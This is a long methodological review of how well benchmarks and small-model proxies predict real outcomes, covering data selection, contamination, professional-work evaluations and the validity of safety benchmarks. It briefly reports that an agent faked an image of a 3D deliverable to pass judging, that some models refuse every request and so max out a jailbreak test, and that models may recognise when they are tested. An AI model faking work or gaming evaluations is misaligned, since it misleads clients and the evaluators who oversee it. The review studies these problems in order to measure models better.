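Wang and colleagues completed more than 20,000 training runs in total. In the main experiment, they trained models on each of 23 datasets and ranked the datasets by the models' loss on held-out text. The proxy models had 70 to 125 million parameters and came from three model families. At the learning rates people normally use for such models, the proxy rankings had a correlation below 0.75 with the ranking at 774 million parameters. At rates below 10⁻⁴, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three families.

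If the losses are roughly normally distributed, those correlations correspond to ranking about 78% and 88% of pairs correctly. The first figure is close to DataDecide's 80%, so proxies trained at ordinary rates are still far better than guessing. But a developer who tried only the proxy's top few datasets at full size could end up with a loss more than 0.25 above the best available.

Wang and colleagues explain the effect by considering a single training step:

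change in validation loss ≈ −*ηa* + ½*η*²*b*

Here *η* is the learning rate. The term *a* is larger when the step that best fits the training data also lowers the validation loss, and *b* reflects how sharply the validation loss curves along that step. Suppose dataset A has *a* = 1 and *b* = 6, while dataset B has *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 1. At *η* = 0.01, A lowers the loss more than B, by 0.0097 compared with 0.0080. At *η* = 0.1, B lowers it more, by 0.075 compared with 0.070. When the learning rate is tiny, the curvature hardly matters, and *a* tends to rank datasets the same way in small and large models.

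One of their measurements supports this explanation. They added up *a* over the first 2,000 steps of the small model's training. The total had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with the large model's loss, even at learning rates where the small model's loss had a correlation below 0.4.

The explanation is incomplete, because the large model is trained at an ordinary learning rate, where curvature does matter. Wang and colleagues prove that the ranking carries over for random-feature models, which are much simpler than language models. For language models they rely on experiments, with target models of at most a billion parameters. The loss of a model trained at a tiny learning rate also mostly reflects how similar the training data is to the validation text. It probably predicts the large model's loss on that text better than it predicts skills such as coding, although the rankings also improved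 on most of the five benchmarks they tried.

The study also assumes that someone will tune the large model's training to the chosen dataset. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues searched a grid of six learning rates, four batch sizes and three strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), and used the best loss. This matches companies where one team picks the data and another tunes the training. DataDecide instead used one fixed combination of settings at each size. A developer who won't tune the large model needs the ranking under the fixed settings, and the tiny-rate method might choose a dataset that performs best only after tuning.

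Other training settings affected the rank correlation less. With small learning rates, it stayed above 0.90 across the batch sizes and weight decays tested. It stayed above 0.85 from 20 to 160 training tokens per parameter, though that test used only 14 datasets and a 410-million-parameter target. All the models trained on their data only once, so the results don't cover training that repeats scarce data.

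### From pretraining to fine-tuning

Developers test models before fine-tuning to choose pretraining data, but people use the fine-tuned versions. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models' ranking stays the same after fine-tuning. They pretrained models on nine data mixtures at each of two sizes, fine-tuned them all on the same collection of instructions, and tested them on 20 benchmarks before and after. For each benchmark, they computed Pearson's *r* between the two sets of scores.

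Every correlation therefore rests on nine models. The table adds the 95% intervals that Fisher's transformation gives for that number.

| Benchmark | 240 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.99 (0.95 to 1.00) | 0.99 (0.95 to 1.00) |
| WinoGrande | −0.31 (−0.81 to 0.45) | 0.32 (−0.44 to 0.81) |
| MNLI | −0.34 (−0.82 to 0.42) | 0.53 (−0.21 to 0.88) |

The HellaSwag result is convincing even with so few models. WinoGrande (identifying what a pronoun refers to) and MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another) appear to become better predictors as models grow, but the intervals for the two sizes overlap heavily. If we treat the two sizes as independent, the change has a *p*-value of about 0.26 for WinoGrande and 0.10 for MNLI, and with 20 benchmarks a few changes this large are likely by chance. Floor effects in the smaller models could also contribute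 to the apparent improvement.

The fine-tuning also differed between sizes. The smaller models went through the instructions five times, and the larger ones ten times at half the learning rate, so any real change could come from the fine-tuning rather than model size. A developer can reasonably conclude that HellaSwag scores before fine-tuning predict HellaSwag scores after it, but whether the same is true for WinoGrande and MNLI is still unknown.

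*Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) compares variants of a billion-parameter model and finds that perplexity, a transformation of the loss, is not enough to predict their scores after fine-tuning. The paper's alternative proxies cut the error rate by more than half.

Many developers follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. According to *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), a high score after fine-tuning can be misleading about the score after reinforcement learning, partly because simple or repeated data tends to raise fine-tuning scores. Two other measures predicted the final maths results better, raising the rank correlation by up to 0.5: the loss on held-out reasoning examples and the share of problems the model solved at least once in many attempts.

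*On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that its test of base models (models that have only been pretrained) predicted how they ranked after reinforcement learning. The check covered three models, so a random ordering would match one time in six.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Models also differ in how much they were trained on the kind of question a test uses. If two models have equal medical knowledge but only one was trained on thousands of multiple-choice medical questions, that model will probably score higher on a medical exam. The exam then measures the effect of that training as well as medical knowledge.

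In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tried to remove this advantage by fine-tuning every model on a benchmark's training questions before testing it on the separate test questions. They did this for 61 models on 24 benchmarks. The average Kendall's *τ* between pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks put about 88% of model pairs in the same order on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, the average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

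Benchmarks can agree more with each other without predicting anything else better. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and after fine-tuning, the main component of their scores rose with pretraining compute. Much of the new agreement may therefore reflect differences in scale that fine-tuning reveals. Zhang and colleagues also excluded six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models.

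Train-before-test measures a model's potential, meaning how well it can do after training for the task. This is what a hospital needs to know if it plans to fine-tune an open model on its own records, but a hospital that will use a commercial chatbot unmodified needs to know how well the chatbot works now, and may benefit from some of the prior practice that the method cancels out. König and colleagues similarly argue that in pretraining research, fine-tuning the models first threatens construct validity because it changes the question from how pretraining affects capability to how adaptable the models are.

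The method also has practical limits. Many benchmarks no longer come with training questions, and some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models. Zhang and colleagues recommend using the method alongside ordinary testing, not in place of it.

### Optimising against the proxy

Using a proxy to select models can weaken its link to the outcome, even if the original validation was sound. Suppose a proxy score equals the outcome plus independent noise of the same variance. Models that score 10 points above the mean on the proxy will then be, on average, only 5 points above the mean on the outcome, because half of their lead is noise. Trying more candidates raises the winning score, but about half of the increase is noise too. König and colleagues describe developers who test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score, which makes their training choices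 look better than they are.

Training on the proxy does more damage, because it can raise the score without changing the outcome. In the five-model example from earlier, model C has a proxy score of 60 and an outcome of 12. If its developer trains it on similar questions until it scores 85, and the outcome stays at 12, Pearson's *r* across the five models falls from 0.87 to 0.48. C then has the highest proxy score, and the regret rises from 2 points to 18. If every developer had raised their model's score by the same 25 points, *r* and the regret would not have changed.

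*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) examines the effect of contamination, the leakage of test questions into training data, on model rankings. The study compared 47 public models' answers to original benchmark questions and to paraphrases. A model that has memorised a question should do worse on the paraphrase. The rankings from the two sets had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

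Their method could detect real cheating. When they added deliberately contaminated models to a ranking on GSM8K, the most heavily contaminated one fell 17 places on the paraphrased questions. But the public models, which include Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, are now old. They also differ widely in ability, so score inflation that leaves their order unchanged could easily reorder models that are closer in ability.

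Contamination varies much more among more recent models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models by giving them a few solved examples and one benchmark question, then letting them keep writing. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from Baidu, wrote out other questions from the same benchmark with their answers, reproducing 96% of HumanEval and 85% of OpenBookQA. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

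The researchers then marked every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last of the four models, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. This rule is deliberately harsh, since a model might have solved some leaked questions anyway. On OpenBookQA, ERNIE's score fell from 98.6 to 14.2, even though it correctly answered about 97% of the questions not flagged as leaked, some of which may have leaked undetected. The adjusted average is best read as a lower bound, and ERNIE's true rank could be anywhere from first to last.

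Developers can also optimise for a benchmark without using its test questions, by training on similar ones. One sign of this is a drop in scores when the tasks change slightly. On 89 coding tasks with altered requirements or starting code, Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. The two models stayed in the same order, and the altered tasks may simply be harder. Xiao and Cheng found that paraphrasing HellaSwag lowered even clean models' accuracy by about 21 points, so a drop is evidence of overfitting only if it exceeds the drop for a clean model.

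A benchmark's correlations with other benchmarks can also reveal that some models' scores are inflated more than others. In a simulation, *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) raised the scores of a random 30% of models on one benchmark, which made that benchmark harder to predict from the rest. Choosing benchmarks because they seem to add new information can therefore favor inflated ones. One selection method that favors hard-to-predict benchmarks moved the inflated benchmark from 57th place to a median of 10th.

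### What to vary

König and colleagues group the threats to this kind of research by four types of validity. One of these, statistical validity, is whether an estimate from a limited sample is reliable. Experiments with small models mainly risk external validity, but they can do well on statistical and internal validity because researchers can control and repeat the training.

Comparisons of public models include full-sized models, but their main weakness is internal validity. Newer models tend to have both newer designs and more training data that resembles the benchmarks, so a researcher can't easily tell which raised the scores. Few developers publish their full training recipes, which limits the sample, and an average over many model families may not hold for any particular family. A researcher who combines several approaches takes on the threats to validity that come with each.

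The table applies these types to the conditions a developer can vary when validating a proxy.

| Condition | How to vary it | Validity at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting point and data order | Repeat the runs | Statistical |
| Learning rate | Add runs at a tenth and a hundredth of the usual rate | External |
| Batch size, weight decay, tokens per parameter | Rerun a few datasets at the extremes of the likely range | External |
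| Model family | Repeat the ranking with a second architecture | External |
| Later training | Fine-tune every proxy on the same data and rank again | Construct |
| Practice and leaked questions | Use paraphrased or newly written questions, with a clean model for comparison | Construct; internal when comparing public models |
| Test conditions | Change the prompt format, the software that runs the test and the number of attempts | Construct |

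The last row matters because a score depends on the testing software and the effort spent getting the model's best performance, as well as on the model (*Benchmark Contamination*, 2026). For a safety test, the test conditions also include whether the model recognises that it is being tested.

Few developers have the budget to test every combination of training conditions. The learning rate is a sensible place to start, since Wang and colleagues found that rankings were more sensitive to it than to the other training settings they varied. Fine-tuning the existing proxies usually takes little compute compared with pretraining new ones. If two datasets swap ranks under a plausible change of conditions, the developer should rely on the conditions closest to the planned large run, or treat the datasets as tied and choose the cheaper one.

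## Comparing benchmark scores with the results of real work

Nearly every outcome discussed so far is a score on another test. A company that wants a model for paid work cares about other outcomes, such as whether clients accept the model's work. These cost more to observe because people have to judge them, and the judges often disagree.

### Choosing the outcome and the judges

Two benchmarks published in October 2025 compared AI output with the work of paid professionals. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) took tasks from 44 occupations and had experts in each occupation rank AI and human work without being told which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional on 47.6% of tasks. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) used 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Three judges decided by majority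 whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects (2.5%).

The two figures are so far apart partly because the tasks differ. GDPval tasks average about seven hours of an expert's time and come with all the necessary context. The freelance projects average 29 hours, and many require video, sound or 3D models. A company should therefore choose the outcome closest to the decision it has to make, and have it judged by the people who would judge the work in practice, such as clients for a commissioned design.

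Neither benchmark includes an actual sale or work that involves talking to clients or colleagues. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness. But they argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can take over a whole profession.

To measure how inconsistent the judges are, researchers have several people judge the same work and compare their agreement with what chance would produce:

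chance-corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Mazeika and colleagues report that judges agreed 94.4% of the time on whether work was acceptable. Almost all of the work was bad, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would agree 94.2% of the time. When the same judges compared two AI deliverables and could also call a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement on these comparisons is a modest 0.36. GDPval's experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time.

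Averaging over many tasks and judges reduces random disagreement, but it doesn't help if all the judges are too strict or too lenient. One way to detect this is to give the judges work known to be good.

### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A problem counts as solved if the agent's code passes automated tests. The projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable and whether it breaks anything the tests don't catch.

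In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a comparison of whether code changes pass tests and whether maintainers would accept them. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests, and checked this assumption with the 31 that had failed. Those 31 covered 27 problems, and the maintainers would have accepted a failed change for only one of them.

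The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment.

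The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI code as often as good human code. It also depends on a baseline estimated from only 47 changes, with a 95% interval of about 54% to 80%. METR's standard error omits this uncertainty. The two reported gaps imply that the maintainers accepted solutions to about 23% of problems, so the adjusted gap would be about 16 points with a baseline of 54% and about 29 with a baseline of 80%. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but the gap is very unlikely to be zero.

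METR also found that maintainer acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than test scores. These data can't establish whether the gap is growing.

METR doesn't conclude that the agents couldn't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is well behind current ones.

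The study is much stronger evidence about the models' level of performance than about their ranking. The three best models each had 60 to 63 changes that passed the tests, which is too close to rank them. Maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of the Claude models, a difference that matters to buyers but that the tests don't measure.

Automated tests can also reject good work. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI audited a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, while others let incomplete solutions pass. The best score was 80.3%, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark.

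### Models alone and models with users

Many people use a model by talking to it, so the outcome also depends on what they ask and whether they believe the answer. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured this with 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b each answered every question 50 times. Recruited participants then answered the same questions in conversation with one of the models, and were paid a small bonus for each correct answer.

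The usual way of running MMLU, which makes the model reply with a single letter, produced scores that differed from the accuracy of people using the model by 21 percentage points on average. Letting the model answer freely cut the difference to 10 points. On individual questions, the model's free-text accuracy correlated at about 0.45 with that of people using it. Sampling noise can't explain this low correlation, because Chang and colleagues calculated that it would have been at least 0.88 if people with the model had been exactly as accurate as the model alone.

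That correlation is across questions, so it doesn't show whether MMLU ranks models correctly. GPT-4o's lead over the weaker model shrank from 25 points when the models worked alone to 9 when people used them, or to 5 when people tried each question themselves first. A buyer who relied on the benchmark would have picked the better model but greatly overestimated the benefit of paying more for it. The lead probably shrank because people left out information that the benchmark always supplies and because they caught some of the weaker model's mistakes.

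A randomised trial of medical advice found a much larger loss. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical situations. Participants had to name relevant conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

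| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right action about as often as the people who used a model, and was better at naming conditions. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, people often didn't include it in their answer.

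Three doctors revised each of the ten situations until they all agreed on the right action, and four other doctors then independently listed the relevant conditions. This makes the scoring dependable, but it restricts the trial to cases that are clear to a doctor. The participants also weren't ill, and the models date from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for real patients and current models.

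The trial also tested two cheaper proxies. The first was a set of 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. The models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with participants' scores in the corresponding situations, and in some cases the models scored above 80% where participants scored below 20%. The second proxy replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores were unrelated to which situations real people found hard.

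Simulated users may work better after training on real conversations. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned a simulator on part of their data, and its correlation with real users' accuracy on new questions rose by 22 to 26 points. A developer would still need to collect real conversations and recheck the simulator when a new model changes how people behave.

### Ordinary benchmarks and the Remote Labor Index

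Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported in mid-2026 that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the newer model. Part of the rise since 2025 may come from better set-ups. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project, while Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours, and a second agent that criticised its work.

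Anthropic's table has four models' scores on the Remote Labor Index and on ordinary benchmarks. Here are two of those ordinary benchmarks, a coding test and a test of office work, with all scores in percent.

| Model | Remote Labor Index | FrontierCode 2.0 | AA-Briefcase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3 | 49.1 | 66.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3 | 45.5 | 61.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8 | 42.8 | 52.0 |
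| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9 | 32.4 | 61.5 |

Nine benchmarks in the full table cover all four models. Three of them, including FrontierCode and a robotics simulation, rank the models exactly as the Remote Labor Index does. Five differ from the index on one of the six pairs of models. AA-Briefcase differs on two, even though office work seems closer to freelancing than robotics does.

It would be a mistake to conclude that robotics predicts freelance work better. The lower three models completed about 51, 50 and 43 of the 240 projects. The gap between the first and last of these is 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.6 if we treat the results as independent. The index clearly separates only Fable 5.2 from the rest, and all nine benchmarks also put Fable 5.2 first. (AA-Briefcase has a second score, based on head-to-head comparisons, that puts Opus 5.5 slightly ahead.)

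The benchmarks are much worse at predicting the level of the index. From Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5, the FrontierCode score rises by 13.1 points and the index by 3.4. From Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, FrontierCode rises by only 3.6 points, but the index rises by 20.

The Center for AI Safety also found that models did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. This mix of projects therefore can't be used to measure a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, as METR does mainly for software.

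An automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety also misjudged absolute performance. The center adjusted the judge's threshold so that it accepted about 3% of work from four earlier models, as human judges had. The automated judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. Its ranking of the models still had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a 3D model. A judge could detect this only by opening and inspecting the 3D file, which current agents do poorly.

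### Predicting GDPval scores for each occupation

GDPval's human grading is expensive, so a cheap proxy would be useful. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2026) built benchmarks for 43 of GDPval's occupations by having a language model play a worker and write realistic requests. Another model judged the answers. The paper estimates that writing the requests cost less than $1,000, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's tasks.

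The rank correlation between the proxy benchmark and GDPval, computed across ten models within each occupation, averaged 0.67 over 43 occupations. For a single occupation, a correlation of 0.67 has a 95% interval of about −0.01 to 0.93. Averaging over occupations reduces the noise from individual tasks, but every occupation uses the same ten models, eight of them from OpenAI or Google.

A correlation of 0.67 is also about what two randomly chosen benchmarks would show, given Epoch AI's median of 0.73. Wan and colleagues therefore compared their benchmarks with general ones and found that theirs predicted GDPval at least as well in most cases. This is some evidence that matching a benchmark to the occupation helps, although Zhu found that GDPval and similar benchmarks don't form a separate factor. The cheap benchmarks can't directly predict the level of a model's GDPval score, because they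 compare each model with o3-mini, while GDPval compares it with a professional.

### How many models a comparison needs

Most of these studies judged hundreds or thousands of pieces of work but compared very few models. The table shows how high a Pearson correlation across models must be for its 95% confidence interval, calculated with Fisher's transformation, to be entirely above zero.

| Study | Models | Smallest clearly positive correlation |
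|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 2 | None |
| Medical advice trial | 3 | None |
| Anthropic's Remote Labor Index comparison | 4 | 0.96 |
| METR's maintainer study | 5 | 0.88 |
| Wan and colleagues | 10 | 0.63 |

A correlation computed from only two models is always 1 or −1, whatever the benchmark measures, because two points lie on a straight line. Only the study by Wan and colleagues has enough models for even a rough estimate, and the outcome it measures is another benchmark rather than real work. The other studies can show that a benchmark overstates or understates how well a model does real work, because that takes only one model and enough judged examples of its work.

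Adding models to a comparison doesn't help if they all score about the same. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard listed 15 entries in mid-2026, but nine had completed only two to six projects each, so the order of those nine is mostly luck. Newer models score far enough above zero that the index could now be useful for validating other benchmarks, if someone ran it on ten or more of these models.

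Because human judging on that scale is expensive, a developer can use an automated judge that has been checked against people to rank all the candidates, then have people judge a random sample of work from the one or two finalists. The developer needs a fresh human sample for each new model, because the Center for AI Safety's automated judge went wrong on exactly the models newer than those used to calibrate it.

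## What safety benchmarks track

A safety benchmark is meant to predict harm in use, which is rare and hard to observe. Before collecting data on harm, an evaluator can easily check what else the score correlates with. If a safety test ranks models almost exactly as a maths test does, it probably predicts little harm that the maths test doesn't.

Some safety benchmarks test an ability, such as knowing the facts needed to make a biological weapon, while others test a tendency, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. A model may recognise flattery and still flatter people, so a good score on an ability test is weak evidence about the matching tendency.

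### Correlation with general capability

The usual starting point is Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, who measured how closely common safety benchmarks follow general capability. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K, and rescale each benchmark to the same mean and variance.
2. Compute the first principal component, which explained about 71% of the variance, and use each model's position on it as a capability score.
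3. Orient every safety benchmark so that higher means safer, and compute its rank correlation with the capability score.

The correlations ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
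| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite prompts designed to get round refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm to others in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
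| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks correlated at 0.675 on average. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability and training compute. This creates a danger they call safetywashing, presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. Suppose that among existing models, a truthfulness score rises by 4 points per unit of capability. A developer releases a model that is 2.5 units more capable than its predecessor and scores 10 points higher. The gain is real, but all 10 points would be expected from the extra capability.

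The choice of metric alone can create this problem. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose model A is 60% confident in every answer and is right 60% of the time, while model B is 98% confident and right 90% of the time. A is perfectly calibrated and B is overconfident by 8 points. But B has the better Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, where lower is better), about 0.10 compared with 0.24 for A, because it is more accurate. Across the chat models, performance on the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.955, whereas a direct measure of calibration error correlated at only 0.20.

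WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, correlates strongly with capability, and the correlation is negative only because the researchers reversed the scale. The benchmark still mostly tracks capability, but the reversal makes it hard to use for safetywashing, since a more capable model scores worse unless its developer suppresses the knowledge.

A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues point out. A benchmark that assigned random scores would have a correlation of about zero. The low values are also imprecise. With 26 models, the 95% interval for the jailbreak correlation runs from about −0.63 to 0.09.

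### When capability really does prevent harm

More capable models may cause fewer accidents, as Ren and colleagues accept. An agent that confuses two folders may delete the wrong one, and a more capable agent will presumably do so less often. A valid test for this kind of accident should therefore correlate with capability, so the correlation doesn't show that the test is invalid. The evaluator needs to know whether the test predicts accidents better than the capability score alone, and that requires data on accidents.

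The risk of deliberate misuse, by contrast, probably rises with capability, because a more capable model gives an attacker better help. A single safety score that combines accidents and misuse could therefore stay flat while both risks change.

Ren and colleagues also argue that if a safety property improves with capability anyway, researchers should work on problems that scaling won't solve. This seems like reasonable advice about research priorities, but it doesn't affect whether a test of that property is valid.

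More recent studies suggest that the link between capability and safety depends heavily on which models are included. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and its misalignment measure across 21 models. Among 19 models added later, the correlation was 0.07, which brought the figure for all 40 to −0.16. Before the last models were added, the researchers predicted a value between −0.20 and 0.25. The result fell within that range, but the confidence interval still includes −0.44, so the relationship may not have weakened. Correlations within each developer's models were positive for some developers and negative for others, and averaged −0.14.

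In the same audit, 11 of the 22 models got the maximum score on one jailbreak test by refusing every request, so the test couldn't rank those models against each other. No model's average score across three published attack templates reached the maximum.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models' tendencies, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet both had high ratings, but Gemini's safety score was one of the worst and Claude's was much better. However, LMArena ratings correlated with capability at 0.62 in the *Safetywashing* data, and using an imperfect measure of capability tends to lower any correlation.

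*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 model-language pairs, MMLU accuracy had a correlation of −0.47 with attack success rate. After the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03, so a model wasn't noticeably safer in the languages it handled unusually well. The subtraction also removes overall differences between models, so the second correlation can't be used to judge whether more capable models are safer in general.

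A safety score sometimes tracks something outside the model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got perfect scores because their developers' moderation filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. These scores are useful to a customer who will use the same filtered service, but they are not evidence of how either model would behave without the filter.

### Agreement between tests with the same name

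Desai and colleagues used their 53 models, 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks to test convergent validity, the agreement between tests of the same concept. They assigned each benchmark a concept, such as refusal or bias, based mostly on its designers' description.

They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one, and four others whose rankings mainly reflected whether models followed the answer format. In bAbI, one of the second four, the instructions were to answer with a single word, but 52 questions had two-word answers such as "west north", and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

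On the remaining 48 benchmarks, the average rank correlation between tests of the same concept was 0.29 higher for capability concepts than for safety concepts. Many pairs of refusal, bias or safety-detection tests had correlations near or below zero. The gap was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so older models don't explain it.

Desai and colleagues also predicted models' results on individual held-out questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they compared predictions that used one ability score per model for both benchmarks with predictions that used a separate score for each. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the prediction ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Separate scores raised the AUC by 0.012 for capability tests of the same concept and by 0.032 for safety tests of the same concept. Both gains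 are small, but they are consistent with the rankings.

Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with tests of other safety concepts. The average difference was only 0.04, which weakens this result as evidence of safetywashing.

Refusal and over-refusal scores were more clearly related, with an average correlation of −0.42. A model scores well on refusal tests by turning down harmful requests, and on over-refusal tests by answering harmless ones that look harmful. A developer can raise a refusal score just by making the model refuse more of everything, so neither score means much on its own.

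Weak agreement doesn't prove that the tests are badly made. Desai and colleagues caution that a safety concept may have several dimensions, and compare this to the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs, including pulse and muscle tone, that needn't correlate with one another. Bias in hiring decisions and bias in stories could likewise both be worth measuring even if they don't predict each other. Each test may then be valid for its own part of the concept, but a developer can't use just one of them to support a claim about bias in general.

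### The effect of scoring format

Tests can also agree because they share a method. Desai and colleagues compared scores for gender bias and racial bias from several benchmarks. Gender and racial bias scores from the same benchmark agreed more than gender bias scores from different benchmarks; their average correlation was 0.72 higher. If the benchmarks measured these concepts well, the gender bias scores should have agreed more.

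They then used a regression across all the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks to predict how strongly each pair would correlate, based on whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format. With three formats (multiple choice, free text matched to a fixed answer, and free text graded by a language model), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. With two formats (graded by a language model or not), it was 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept.

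The second pair of numbers is less decisive than it looks, because grading method and test type overlap almost completely in this comparison. Every benchmark graded by a language model is a refusal test, and only one refusal test uses another format, so the regression can hardly separate the two effects. The exception, a multiple-choice version of SGBench, grouped with other multiple-choice tests and not with the other refusal tests. A format effect would produce this result, but the evidence comes from only one benchmark.

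Other evidence supports the idea that test format affects measured bias. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that gender bias often appears larger when measured from the text a model writes than from its token probabilities. Small changes to the prompt also shifted the results. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, found that widely used methods of measuring bias rank the same models differently.

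### Why BBQ accuracy sides with reasoning

BBQ is a set of questions about social situations, some of which don't contain enough information to answer. For example, a question might read "Maria and John go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A model might pick John because it is biased or because it reasons poorly.

Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. The average correlation, ignoring sign, was higher by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). When they applied the same calculation to OR-Bench, an over-refusal test, the result strongly supported its existing label over every capability concept they tried, so the method doesn't simply relabel everything as capability.

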